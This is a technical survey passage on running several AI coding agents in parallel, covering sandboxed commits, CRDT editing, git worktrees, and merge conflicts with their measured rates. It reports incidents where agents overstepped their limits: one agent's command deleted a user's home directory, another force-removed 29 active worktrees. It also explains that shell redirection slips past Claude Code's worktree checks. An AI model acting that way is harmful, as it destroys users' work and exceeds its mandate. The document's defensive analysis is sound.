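Shell commands bypass these checks. A formatter, a script or a redirection such as `echo "timeout: 60" > config.yml` writes directly to disk. The command `sed -i 's/timeout: 30/timeout: 60/' config.yml` looks for the old text, but if it finds none, it changes nothing and still reports success. Agents have ordinary reasons to use the shell. For example, when the Edit tool can't handle a file's text encoding, its error message suggests using a shell command instead.

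A check that covers every write must also control the shell, for example by running commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces.

### Aegis OS and the all-or-nothing commit

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) takes this approach. Each agent works in a private copy of the repository, and a sandbox stops its commands from writing to the live one. When the agent finishes, it asks Aegis to commit, which here means copying the agent's changes into the live repository. Aegis then compares three versions of each file: the live file, the agent's version, and the baseline saved when the agent started or last committed.

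If the live file still matches the baseline, the agent's version replaces it. If the live file has changed, Aegis works out which lines each side changed and combines the changes that don't overlap. If both sides changed the same lines in incompatible ways, Aegis rejects the whole set of changes and returns the line numbers.

Nothing reaches the live repository until every file has passed the conflict check. This matters when, for example, an agent has changed a function in one file and the calls to it in another. If only the second file has a conflict, saving the first alone would break the program.

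Aegis can also run a test command before it changes any live files. It merges the latest live changes into the agent's private copy and runs the command there. If the command fails, the live repository stays as it was and the agent receives the error messages.

Zhao compared Aegis with agents writing directly to a shared Rust file:

| Test | Direct writing | Aegis OS |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents change different functions | 1 of 3 edits kept | 3 of 3 edits kept |
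| Two agents change the same line, 10 trials | 0 conflicts detected | 10 conflicts detected |
| One agent renames a function and another calls the old name, 10 trials | 0 conflicts detected | 10 conflicts detected |

Scripts supplied the edits, so these results show that the mechanism works on the chosen conflicts, but not what share of conflicts it would catch in real work. The last row is a build conflict, in which two changes merge without a textual conflict but the result does not compile. The compiler catches this easily, but an error that compiles would get through unless the test command happened to trigger it.

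Zhao also tested the system with individual parts disabled. Without the three-way merge, all ten test commits overwrote another writer's edit. Without the advance check of each whole set, all ten conflicting sets were only partly applied.

The merge takes about 0.4 milliseconds. A quick compiler check adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a full test suite can take minutes, during which someone else may change the live files. Aegis compares the files again before saving, which protects that change, but the sequence Zhao describes doesn't include a second test of the combined result.

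The agent can't damage the live files while it works, so the user only has to approve the commit. Over 1,500 scripted tool calls, this cut approval prompts from 860 to 50.

Zhao's guarantees depend on the user disabling or redirecting the agent's ordinary shell and file tools. People's editors also remain outside the system. Aegis accounts for changes a person has saved but can't detect unsaved ones.

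### ATM and permission before writing

Aegis compares finished edits, so an agent can still complete changes that conflict with someone else's. In *ATM*, Huang (2026) adds a check before the write. The agent submits a patch or a structured description of its intended change, and a program called the broker compares it with the other changes in progress.

To compare changes, ATM uses an adapter for each language or file format. The adapter divides files into small units called atoms, such as a function or a record in a data file, and lists what each change would read and write. The broker can then let two changes go ahead in parallel, combine them by a fixed rule, make one wait, or, if the broker doesn't have enough information, block a change.

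It applies up to seven checks on things such as shared registries, dependencies and overlapping line ranges, with a lock on the whole file as the last resort. A separate program, the steward, writes the approved change after checking that the file's hash still matches.

In the configuration example, the timeout and the number of attempts would be separate atoms. If the adapter declares that the 200-second limit depends on both, the broker can make B wait for A. If the adapter does not account for the limit, ATM may approve both changes, and the jobs will then start failing. Huang therefore assumes that adapters report too many possible conflicts rather than too few. ATM also requires all shared writes to go through the steward, and it covers only one controlled environment, such as a single machine or server.

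The controlled evaluation has 20 distinct scenarios, which yield 42 comparisons because some run in several modes. Huang also reports a three-week trial by an outside adopter and three archived cases of agents working on the same file. Huang presents this as evidence that the method is feasible, not that it beats other forms of concurrency control. The scenarios don't show whether dividing files into atoms saves enough waiting time, compared with locking whole files, to justify writing and maintaining the adapters.

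### Unsaved edits and the live document

All of these checks use versions on disk, but a person's latest typing may exist only in the editor's memory. In Google's Antigravity editor, autosave can save an empty version of a file while an agent is creating it. The agent then finds that the file already exists and skips the rest of its write, and the generated text is lost.

Other editors have related problems. VS Code has an open request for a "strict mode" to stop concurrent agent edits from corrupting files, and a separate report describes GitHub Copilot applying edits from earlier in the conversation that later ones had replaced. The developers of the Zed editor are tracking the question of how an agent should write to a file that has unsaved changes. These reports don't establish how often such problems occur.

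Optimistic control is a poor fit for live shared documents. People would not accept an editor that rejected their keystrokes and made them reread the file. If the editor rejected the agent's writes instead, the agent might have to wait until the person stopped typing.

Alternatively, the agent can edit the live document as another person would in a shared online document. Its changes then arrive as small insertions and deletions alongside the user's, and neither writer replaces the whole file. The system needs a way to combine edits that people and agents make at the same time.

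### How a CRDT combines two insertions

Suppose writers A and B are editing a document that contains `ab`. A inserts X between the letters while B adds Y at the end. If the edits refer to positions, A sends "insert X at position 1" and B sends "insert Y at position 2". A's copy is already `aXb` when B's edit arrives, so position 2 is now before the b and the result is `aXYb`. B's copy ends up as `aXbY`, so the two copies no longer match.

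A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, is a data structure whose concurrent edits always combine to the same result on every copy. For text, it can do this by giving each character a permanent identifier. B's edit then becomes "insert Y after b", which produces `aXbY` on both copies whichever edit arrives first. If both writers insert something after the `a`, both insertions stay, and a fixed rule, such as the order of the writers' identifiers, decides which comes first.

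Keeping both insertions prevents lost text, but the result may be nonsense. Suppose A and B each delete the 30 from `timeout: 30`, and A inserts 60 while B inserts 45. The merged line reads `timeout: 6045` or `timeout: 4560`. All copies are identical and no error appears, but the program now waits more than an hour for a reply. Cho and Lee (2026) point out in *AgentRoom* that if two incompatible versions of a function's first line are inserted at the same place, both will survive and the program won't compile.

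### Testing agents in a shared document

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested groups of agents in a CRDT document. One agent wrote an outline of a small web program with placeholders for the missing parts, and up to five others filled them in. To claim a placeholder, an agent wrote its name next to it, waited 50 milliseconds for the copies to synchronise, and went ahead if its name was still there. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six tasks, with 50 parallel and 50 sequential runs of each, 600 in all.

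| Task | Sequential (seconds) | Parallel (seconds) | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45 | 36 | −21.1% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56 | 52 | −7.1% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69 | 64 | −7.2% | −12% |
| Dashboard | 64 | 83 | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56 | 76 | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66 | 93 | +39.4% | +189% |

In the three tasks that slowed down, the parallel agents also wrote far more code. Pugachev attributes most of the delay to the extra code, since the parallel runs were faster per character in five of the six tasks. A user would still wait longer for the program in those three tasks, and the experiment doesn't establish why the agents wrote so much. They may have duplicated work that a single author would have done once and shared between the parts.

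The copies always converged, and no merge needed manual repair. The parallel programs had fewer type errors per 1,000 characters in five of the six tasks, though a language model rated their code quality 7.7% lower.

Pugachev inspected 60 runs for changes that had merged cleanly but didn't fit together, such as duplicate declarations, and estimates that they occurred in 5–10%. The same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average out to 5–10%. Such conflicts clearly occur, but the estimate is too inconsistent to rely on. (The section on merging parallel branches discusses semantic conflicts more fully.)

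Both the parallel and the sequential runs used the CRDT, so the experiment measures the effect of working in parallel and does not compare CRDTs with locks, version checks or separate copies.

AgentRoom comes closer to separating the parts. It also merges edits to shared files through a CRDT, but it adds tools that let an agent claim a file, see who holds the others, and send messages. The software rejects a claim on a file that another agent holds, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing to a file without claiming it. Cho and Lee had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build a financial ledger with at least 15 files, and the same model scored the results from 0 to 1.

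| Arrangement | Mean score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working in three successive phases | 0.333 | 6 |
| Two agents in separate copies, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents sharing files through a CRDT | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with claim and message tools | 0.669 | 14 |

Cho and Lee attribute the gain to explicit coordination rather than the CRDT. Adding the tools raised the score by 0.081, compared with 0.013 for the instructions and 0.031 for sharing files instead of working alone. However, they acknowledge that the true effect of the tools could be zero, because one group had 7 runs and the other had 14.

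The firmest result for AgentRoom is the difference of 0.213 between the full system and two agents working in separate copies (p = 0.003). More than half of that difference, 0.119, appeared when the agents only shared files. The separate copies were also at a severe disadvantage because, if both agents wrote a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one entirely and one agent's update was lost. The result therefore doesn't show that AgentRoom would beat separate copies with a proper merge.

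Nobody tested the claim tools without the CRDT either. Agents that respect claims on whole files rarely edit the same file at once, so the CRDT has few edits to merge. The tools may therefore work about as well on ordinary files.

A small comparison on another task, a trading platform, suggests that claims work better through the claim tool than through chat. When agents announced claims only in chat messages, one of two runs failed because both agents announced theirs at the same time and neither noticed the overlap. All seven runs with the claim tool succeeded. On the ledger, the mean score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

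Neither experiment included a person typing, so the case for letting an agent edit a user's live document rests mainly on how the mechanism works. That case is good for a file the user has open, because the CRDT keeps their keystrokes while the agent writes, but it is weaker for a whole repository. In a live workspace, a half-written function is in everyone's copy of the program as soon as its author starts typing, and an agent that runs the tests at that moment may start debugging code the author hasn't finished.

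## Giving each agent its own working copy

An agent that works in its own copy of the repository never encounters a colleague's half-written function, and its ordinary edits can't overwrite a colleague's file. Programmers can make such a copy by cloning the repository again. Agents usually use a git worktree, an extra working copy that has its own files and branch but shares the same history. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls worktrees the cornerstone of parallel agent work.

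### What `git worktree add` creates

Suppose the repository with the configuration file is in `/work/shop`, and agents A and B each need a copy. From that directory, the user runs one command for each agent:

```
git worktree add -b raise-timeout ../agent-a main
git worktree add -b more-attempts ../agent-b main
```

According to Git's manual, the first command does the following:

1. It creates the branch `raise-timeout`, starting at the latest commit on `main`.
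2. It creates the directory `/work/agent-a` and fills it with the files from that commit.
3. Inside the main repository, it creates a private record at `.git/worktrees/agent-a`. This holds the worktree's HEAD, which says what branch it is on, and its index, the list of file versions that will go into the next commit.
4. It puts a small file named `.git` in the new directory, pointing to that record.

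A now changes the timeout in its own copy of the file, and B changes the attempts in another copy. Both edits survive, each on its own branch. If only one agent uses each worktree, running `git reset --hard` there can't destroy anyone else's uncommitted work.

The separate index also prevents damage from concurrent sessions racing on one index file. *Claude Code ate my repo*, by spikelab, describes this happening with Claude Code sessions. The writer first added two checks as a stopgap. One rebuilds the index if it lists fewer than half the files in the last commit, and the other blocks a commit if it would delete more than ten files and deletions outnumber additions. The writer eventually gave each session its own worktree.

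All worktrees of a repository share its commits, branches, remote and, by default, its settings. Once A commits, B can read the result with `git show raise-timeout:config.yml`, without any network transfer. Worktrees also share stashes (changes set aside with `git stash`), so if A stashes its changes and B then runs `git stash pop`, B may get A's changes.

Shared settings can also make it unclear who wrote what. Marcus' *Git Worktree Isolation* (2026), which documents a system for running several agents on a project, describes setting a different author name in each worktree so that git can attribute every line. By default, though, setting `user.name` with `git config` in one worktree changes it for all of them. Git keeps the names separate only if the user turns on its `worktreeConfig` extension and sets each name with the `--worktree` option.

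Git normally doesn't allow the same branch to be checked out in two worktrees, which prevents a commit in one from moving the branch that the other is using. An agent may run `git checkout main` to get others' latest work, but Keck-Warren warns in *How to run multiple AI agents in parallel with git worktrees* that the command fails if another worktree has `main` checked out. Running `git merge main` brings the same work into the agent's current branch.

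### Clones, containers and virtual machines

Giving each agent a full clone keeps its branches, stashes and settings separate from those of other agents, but the agents then have to push and fetch commits to exchange them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) rejects clones for large repositories because of the disk space and setup time. *AblateCell* (2026), a system that tests many variants of a scientific program, also uses worktrees because it can create and delete them faster than clones. These savings may not matter much for a small repository.

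Neither a worktree nor a clone limits where a program can write. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a user who asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository. The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, and the last argument deleted the user's home directory. A worktree would not have helped, because `~/` means the same directory wherever the command runs.

A container gives programs their own file system and normally their own network ports, but uses the host machine's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system. It generally uses more memory and takes longer to start than a container, but gives stronger separation. Docker sells container software, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, a container without access to the user's home directory would have limited the damage from that particular command.

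| Arrangement | Files and index | Branches and stashes | Ports | User's other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared directory | Shared | Shared | Shared | Exposed |
| Worktree | Separate | Shared | Shared | Exposed |
| Clone | Separate | Separate | Shared | Exposed |
| Container with its own clone | Separate | Separate | Usually separate | Hidden unless the user grants access |
| Virtual machine with its own clone | Separate | Separate | Separate | Hidden unless the user grants access |

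A worktree's `.git` file points to the main repository, so git won't work in a container that has only the worktree's directory. Giving the container access to the main `.git` directory fixes this, but an agent in the container can then damage the history and branches that everyone uses.

### Worktrees in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* explains that the command `claude --worktree feature-auth` starts a session in `.claude/worktrees/feature-auth/` on a new branch. Users can also give a sub-agent its own worktree by adding `isolation: worktree` to its definition. Anthropic says the `/batch` command splits a large change among 5 to 30 sub-agents, each in its own worktree.

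Sessions that the user starts in the background move into a worktree before editing files in a git repository. But a session that the user opens normally and later sends to the background keeps editing the files where it was already working. Agent teams don't use worktrees (Soldani, 2026, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*), so their users have to divide the files among the teammates.

A new worktree starts from the remote repository's default branch, usually `main`, so an agent asked to fix code its user wrote this morning may not have that code. A setting called `head` makes the worktree start from the user's latest local commit instead, so the agent gets unpushed commits but not uncommitted edits.

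*KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that copies the user's uncommitted edits into the new worktree and saves them there as a baseline commit. When the agent finishes, the assistant replays only the changes made after the baseline, so the user's own edits aren't treated as the agent's work. If git can't provide a worktree, for example because the repository has no commits yet, the assistant works directly in the user's files. This lets the task continue, but without the separate copy the user may be expecting to protect their files.

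Once a Claude Code session is in a worktree, four checks guard the main copy. They look at the path of an edit, the directory a command runs in, whether the command points git at the main copy, and whether its text makes clear where git will run. For an agent working in a worktree of `/work/shop`, Anthropic's rules have these results:

| Attempted action | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the Edit or Write tool on `/work/shop/config.yml` | Blocked |
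| Run a shell command from inside `/work/shop` | Blocked |
| Run `git -C /work/shop reset --hard` | Blocked |
| Run a command whose name is computed at runtime | Blocked, with advice on rewriting it |
| Run `cp config.yml /work/shop/config.yml` | Not blocked by these checks |
| Run `echo "timeout: 60" > /work/shop/config.yml` | Not blocked by these checks |

The last two get through because none of the checks tracks which files a shell command writes. The user's permission rules and sandbox still apply to them. Only the working-directory check applies to commands in PowerShell, the Windows shell. The checks should stop most accidents, including an agent resetting the wrong copy, but reliably confining an agent to its own copy still requires a sandbox.

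### What remains shared or missing

A new worktree contains only files that git tracks, so it lacks installed packages. It also lacks `.env`, which often holds passwords and local settings, because projects usually tell git to ignore that file. An agent that starts work immediately may get test failures unrelated to its task.

Claude Code can copy ignored files automatically if the project lists them in a file named `.worktreeinclude`. This solves one problem and can create another, since a copied `.env` points every agent to the same port and database, with the same passwords. Keck-Warren recommends a setup script that installs the packages and gives each worktree its own port and database name. (The section on databases explains why this separation matters.)

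In Keck-Warren's example, a web server started in the first worktree takes port 8000. Because that port is busy, the same command in the second worktree starts a server on port 8001. An agent in the second worktree that doesn't notice the change and opens port 8000 will test the first worktree's version of the program. It could then report a bug that its own code doesn't have, or report that its code works when it doesn't.

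Worktrees also share temporary directories and the tools installed on the machine. The two sub-agents that kept deleting `/tmp/t1` in the study by Li and colleagues would have collided in the same way even in separate worktrees.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's background sessions sign in with the same stored credentials as the user's other sessions. If the user approves a shell command in one worktree and chooses not to be asked again, that approval usually also applies in every other worktree of the repository, and it remains after the first worktree is deleted. A command that was safe in a throwaway copy may then run without a prompt in the user's main copy.

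### Disk space and cleanup

Worktrees save disk space by sharing the repository's history, but each has its own source files and usually its own packages and build output. In one developer's repository, agents' worktrees took up 14.8 GB, and a cleanup tool classified none of it as safe to delete.

For JavaScript projects, the package manager pnpm can reduce the disk space used by keeping one copy of each package and linking every worktree to it. Different agents can still install different versions. However, if an agent edits a package's files in place while debugging, it changes the shared copy for every worktree that uses it.

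The command `git worktree remove` refuses to delete a worktree that contains modified or untracked files, but ignored files don't stop it. Nguyễn gives the reason in *worktree remove*, the commit that introduced the command: "Ignored files are not precious." That is true of build output, which can be regenerated. But a project may also ignore `.env` or a local database, and git will delete those without warning.

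Git also doesn't detect whether an agent is still using a worktree, so a user or tool has to run `git worktree lock` to prevent git from removing the directory. Claude Code locks a sub-agent's worktree while the sub-agent is running and unlocks it afterwards. An automatic sweep later removes old worktrees left by sub-agents and background sessions, but keeps any with changed files, untracked files or unpushed commits.

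With the `--force` option, git removes a worktree even if it contains uncommitted work. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one stale worktree whose directory was already gone. The agent did so with `--force`, then offered to clean up the ones Gaubert no longer needed. Gaubert agreed, expecting it to remove only the stale ones, but it ran the forced removal on every worktree in the folder. The branches survived with their last commits, but the uncommitted work in 29 active worktrees was lost. Locking the worktrees would have prevented this, because git removes a locked worktree only if the command includes `--force` twice.

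Cleanup by the editor can be just as destructive. In *Archiving an agent deletes its dirty worktree without confirmation*, a user of the Cursor editor reports that archiving an agent deleted its worktree, often within about 30 seconds, even if it was open. A reply in *Archiving an agent deletes its worktree immediately* acknowledges the problem and recommends committing the work or running `git stash push -u` first. The stash survives the deletion because git keeps it in the main repository. The `-u` option includes untracked files but not ignored ones, so the user has to copy ignored files, such as a local database, separately.

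Another Cursor user lost uncommitted work without archiving anything. The reply in *Worktree lost when model switches* points to a cleanup that runs every six hours by default and deletes the oldest of certain worktrees managed by Cursor. Frequent commits are the best protection against all these accidents, because committed work stays in the repository when a worktree's directory is deleted.

### Less interference, less visibility

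While an agent works in its own copy, nobody else changes its files, so its tests all run against one consistent version of the program. But that version becomes outdated as colleagues finish work in other copies. If B renames a function at 10:05, A can keep writing calls to the old name all afternoon and pass every test in its own worktree. In a shared directory, A might have found the new name the next time it read the file.

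*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) tests whether the protection is worth this loss by comparing a single agent with two versions of a team led by a manager agent. In one version, the team shares a directory and the manager tells its members which files to avoid. In the other, each member has its own worktree. The tasks come from Commit0-Lite, in which agents write software libraries, and PaperBench, in which they reproduce research papers. The table gives scores in percent.

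| Tasks | One agent | Team in a shared directory | Team with worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| PaperBench | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

Worktrees helped on both benchmarks. They helped more on PaperBench, which doesn't specify a file structure for the manager to divide up. On PaperBench, the team sharing a directory did worse than one agent working alone.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* reports a less favorable result for worktrees, which scored about the same as instructions in a shared directory. The paper's explanation is that agents in a shared directory often broke the instructions and silently overwrote each other's work, while agents in worktrees made incompatible decisions and then often failed to reconcile them across several files. Each paper favors its own approach, worktrees in the first and STORM's checks on a shared workspace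 in the second. Together, the results suggest that worktrees help most when the work is hard to divide in advance and the team can combine the results.

Teams can reduce how long agents work from outdated code. Marcus merges each task into `main` as soon as it passes validation, and every agent merges `main` into its own worktree before starting another task. An agent assigned to test a new clock display, for instance, then has the finished display in its worktree. If a merge produces a conflict, Marcus cancels it and sends the agent back to resolve the conflict in its own worktree. During a task, each agent is still unaware of what the others are doing, so shorter tasks help.

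Messages can fill some of that gap. Claude Code sessions in different worktrees can send each other findings, but agents in CooperBench sent vague messages and broke promises, which is a reason not to rely on messages alone.

*Claim Plane* (2026) points out that worktrees also don't establish that two planned changes are compatible. In Bernstein's *Ten agents one release*, ten agents built ten features in separate worktrees. Each agent had written limits on which files it could change, but merging the branches still produced three conflicts.

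## Merging parallel branches

After agents A and B finish in their separate worktrees, one branch has a longer timeout and the other has more attempts. Git can usually merge such branches automatically, but it compares only their text, so the merged program may fail in ways that neither agent's tests could reveal.

### How a three-way merge works

A's file sets the timeout to 60 and B's sets it to 30. From these two versions alone, git can't tell whether A raised the value or B lowered it. It therefore also looks up the last version that the branches had in common, called the base, and compares all three:

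- If only one branch changed a passage since the base, git takes that change.
- If both branches made the same change, git keeps it once.
- If the branches changed the passage differently, git reports a conflict.

| Base | A's branch | B's branch | Merged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| timeout: 30 | timeout: 60 | timeout: 30 | timeout: 60 |
| log: errors | log: errors | log: errors | log: errors |
| attempts: 3 | attempts: 3 | attempts: 5 | attempts: 5 |

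Git treats changes to adjacent lines as overlapping, so without the unchanged line between the two settings, it would report a conflict even though the settings are separate.

Suppose B had also set the timeout to 45. If A then merged B's branch, git would put both versions in the file and stop:

```
<<<<<<< HEAD
timeout: 60
||||||| base
timeout: 30
=======
timeout: 45
>>>>>>> more-attempts
```

Someone now has to choose a value and delete the markers. By default, git leaves out the base version, but setting `merge.conflictStyle` to `diff3` includes it, so an agent can see that both sides started from 30.

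Git also reports a conflict if one branch edits a file that the other deletes, or if both create a file with the same name but different contents. Meiklejohn's two migrations numbered 267 would have caused a conflict of this kind if the two Claude Code instances had worked on separate branches.

### Changes that merge cleanly and still break

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. Git detects only textual conflicts, in which it can't combine the changes. In a build conflict, git combines the changes but the result doesn't compile. In a semantic conflict, the result compiles but behaves wrongly.

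Their example of a build conflict is a function that gains a required parameter while another branch adds a call in the old form. In a Java shop program, it could look like this:

```
// Prices.java, before either change
static double total(List<Double> items)

// Prices.java on A's branch
static double total(List<Double> items, double taxRate)

// Invoice.java, a new file on B's branch
double due = Prices.total(cart);
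```

A updates every existing call to pass a tax rate, and its tests pass. B's branch still has the old function, so B's tests pass too. Only A changed `Prices.java` and only B added `Invoice.java`, so git takes both changes and reports success. The compiler then rejects B's call because it lacks the tax rate. In a language such as Python, which doesn't check calls in advance, the error might not appear until the program tries to create its first invoice.

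*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. One agent speeds up a price service by adding a cache, which keeps copies of prices the service has already looked up. It also changes the existing update function so that updating a price deletes the old copy. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. After the merge, a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, but the service keeps returning 100 from its cache. No error message appears, and each agent's change was correct for the code it started from.

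Xia and colleagues measured such failures by running the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the merged code. They counted a test only if it passed with each change alone and failed on the merged code. In their first attempt, they had tested each change alone only against its own task's tests, so a change that broke the other task's tests by itself looked like a conflict. After they corrected this and discarded the agents' edits to test files, nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared.

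Agents then re-solved 417 pairs of past pull requests to Django, and only 1 of 834 runs showed a conflict. But the tasks came from pull requests that developers had already reviewed and merged, possibly after making them compatible. The researchers had also excluded pairs whose original changes conflicted textually.

In another test, a script changed the interface of a Django function while GPT-5.5 wrote code that had to call it. The researchers had designed the tasks to break, and the merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). Neither result is a good estimate of how often semantic and build conflicts occur in everyday work.

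A short message describing the other change fixed 89 of the 108 runs. However, the researchers generated the message from a finished change, so it was complete and accurate. Agents that message each other while working would often have less information.

### How often agents' branches conflict

Textual conflicts are much easier to count, because researchers can fetch old branches from GitHub and merge them again. *AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) did this for 107,026 pull requests by five coding agents, merging each into its target branch, and found conflicts in 29,609 (27.67%).

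That rate probably overstates how often agent pull requests conflict overall. Ogenrwot and Businge included only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, about 15% of their initial collection. Conflicts can keep a pull request from being merged, so they are likely to be more common in this group.

Larger pull requests conflicted much more often. The conflict rate was about 10% for pull requests with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% for those with a median of 25. Rates also ranged from 15.4% for GitHub Copilot to 32.3% for OpenAI Codex, but that comparison doesn't adjust for change size or project type. Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in at most two files, while the average number of lines inside conflict markers was 540, so a few very large conflicts account for many of the conflicting lines.

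A pull request can conflict with its target branch because of changes made by people or agents. Xu and colleagues studied conflicts between agents, using 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. They found that 79.4% of these pull requests were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. In 99.5% of the overlapping pairs, both pull requests came from the same product, such as Codex.

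Ten very busy repositories supplied 91.4% of the pull request pairs, so the researchers sampled one pair per repository for their merge test. Two pull requests from the same product conflicted in 19.8% of cases, and two from different products in 41.7%.

About 42% of the conflicts git reported were structural, meaning that one agent had deleted a file that the other edited, or both had created the same file with different contents. These are harder to settle line by line, because someone has to decide whether the file should exist or which design to keep. Source code made up 84.4% of the conflicted files, while files that list a project's dependencies, which are often blamed for merge problems, made up only 3.9%.

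### Whether mixing products causes more conflicts

In a later paper, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, the same three researchers compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. They found much weaker evidence for using agents from only one company than the difference between 19.8% and 41.7% might suggest.

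| Sample | Same product | Different products |
|---|---|---|
| All replayed pairs | 119 of 601 (19.8%) | 48 of 115 (41.7%) |
| Matched pairs from 60 repositories | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |

In 39 of the 60 repositories, both pairs had the same outcome. In 15, only the mixed pair conflicted, and in 6, only the same-product pair did. If mixing products made no difference, the conflict in each of the 21 repositories where the outcomes differed would be equally likely to occur in either pair, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time (p = 0.078).

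Repositories that use several products also had more same-product conflicts than the wider sample (28.3% against 19.8%), so part of the original gap comes from the repositories themselves. Some products conflict more often than others even when used alone. Allowing for this, the researchers would expect 37.4% of the mixed pairs to conflict, fairly close to the 41.7% they observed. Sixty repositories are too few to rule out a real effect of mixing products, but the data give little reason to choose a single vendor.

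The later paper also changes how to read the 19.8%. In 79 of the 167 conflicts (47.3%), the two pull requests changed none of the same files. This can happen when the branches start at different times. Suppose pull request A's branch starts on Monday and pull request B's on Friday, and a colleague edits `config.yml` in between. A edits that file and B doesn't, but B's branch contains the colleague's edit. When git merges A with B, it compares both with Monday's version and finds that both sides changed `config.yml`.

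Subramanian and colleagues tried to rebuild these 79 pairs so that both changes started from the same commit. They succeeded with 48, all of which merged without conflict. Many of the "collisions between agents" may therefore have been conflicts between one agent's outdated branch and work already on `main`. A team that starts its agents from the same commit and updates their branches often should avoid many of these conflicts.

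### What this means for five branches

With five branches there are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. If each pair conflicts independently with probability 0.198, the chance of at least one conflict is

1 − (1 − 0.198)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

or about 89%, although any particular pair would probably merge without trouble.

Conflicts between real pairs of branches are unlikely to be independent. If one branch reorganizes half the project, it may conflict with all four others, so conflicts cluster in some batches and more batches have none than if conflicts were independent. Conflict rates also differ between repositories. Suppose pairs never conflict in half of all repositories and conflict 39.6% of the time in the other half. The average is still 19.8%, but the chance that five branches in a randomly chosen repository produce a conflict falls to about 50%. However, pairs of branches from five agents working on the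 same feature would probably conflict more often than pairs from unrelated tasks.

Instead of relying on such estimates, a team can test for conflicts with `git merge-tree`, which tries a merge without changing anyone's files. In Subramanian and colleagues' logs, it took a median of 0.02 seconds, and half a second or less in 95% of cases. A coordinating program can therefore check all ten pairs every time an agent commits, and tell the agents about a conflict while the reasons for their changes are still in their context. This check would still miss the invoice and the price cache, because git merges both without reporting a conflict.

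A coordinator could also delay tasks that seem likely to touch the same files. Subramanian and colleagues simulated this on the histories of 97 repositories. Running one pull request at a time avoided all overlaps in changed files but increased total completion time by 167% in the median repository. Delaying pull requests based on a model's predictions, made from information available when each one opened, avoided about 92% of overlaps and increased completion time by 65%. Both results depend on the assumption that agents would have done exactly the same work after a delay. Most overlaps in files don't lead to a conflict, so delaying tasks seems to take more time than checking merges often.

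### How well simple rules resolve conflicts

The simplest way to resolve a git conflict is to apply a fixed rule, such as always keeping the later pull request's version. Subramanian and colleagues tested several such rules on 1,469 conflicting passages from pairs of agent pull requests in which both were eventually merged. They compared each rule's output with the code that ended up in the repository.

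| Rule | Passages matching the repository's code |
|---|---|
| Keep the later pull request's version | 49.6% |
| Keep the earlier pull request's version | 28.4% |
| Keep both versions | 12.8% |
| Best of these rules, chosen with hindsight | 76.2% |

The last row is an oracle, meaning that it picks whichever rule gives the right answer for each passage. Nobody could use it in practice, but it gives an upper limit for tools that only choose among these three options. The other 23.8% of passages needed something else, such as a new line that serves both purposes. (The three separate rates add up to more than 76.2% because two rules sometimes give the same answer.)

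Keeping the later version is a poor default because it is right about half the time. When it is wrong, it can delete the earlier agent's work and leave no conflict markers in the file, so the merge causes a lost update.

The test doesn't include a language model, so it can't show how much better an agent would do than these rules. It also counts only exact matches with the repository's final code as correct, but that code might contain a mistake or be one of several good answers.

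### How well models resolve conflicts

In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) gave two models merge conflicts from open-source Java projects. Each model received the conflict, the surrounding code and up to four chances to correct an answer that didn't parse or declared something twice. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the answer meant the same as the developer's resolution.

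On conflicts that needed a real decision, GPT-5.4 matched the developer in 27 of 49 cases (55%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 29 of 47 (62%). AutoMerge, the best older merge tool, matched the developer in 18 of 49 (37%). The models did better mostly because they always gave an answer. JDime, another older tool, was right in 17 of the 31 cases it answered (55%), but it often left the conflict for a person to resolve.

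The true rates for the models may be quite a bit higher. In a comparison with 292 human judgments, the judge never accepted a bad answer but rejected 35% of the good ones. If it made errors at the same rates on GPT-5.4's answers, the model's real success rate would be about 85%. That correction is uncertain because the comparison used answers from the older tools. The judge also accepted four of the five model answers that failed the basic test for valid Java, so it was less strict with the models than the comparison suggests.

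A resolver's error rate matters as well as its success rate, since a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) collected 7,938 conflicts in 11 programming languages and allowed models to leave a conflict unresolved. On the Java conflicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the developer's code in 62.5% of cases and produced different code in 34.1%. Grok 4 left 42.4% of the Java conflicts unresolved, so it matched the developer's code less often (39.7%) but also produced different code less often (17.9%).

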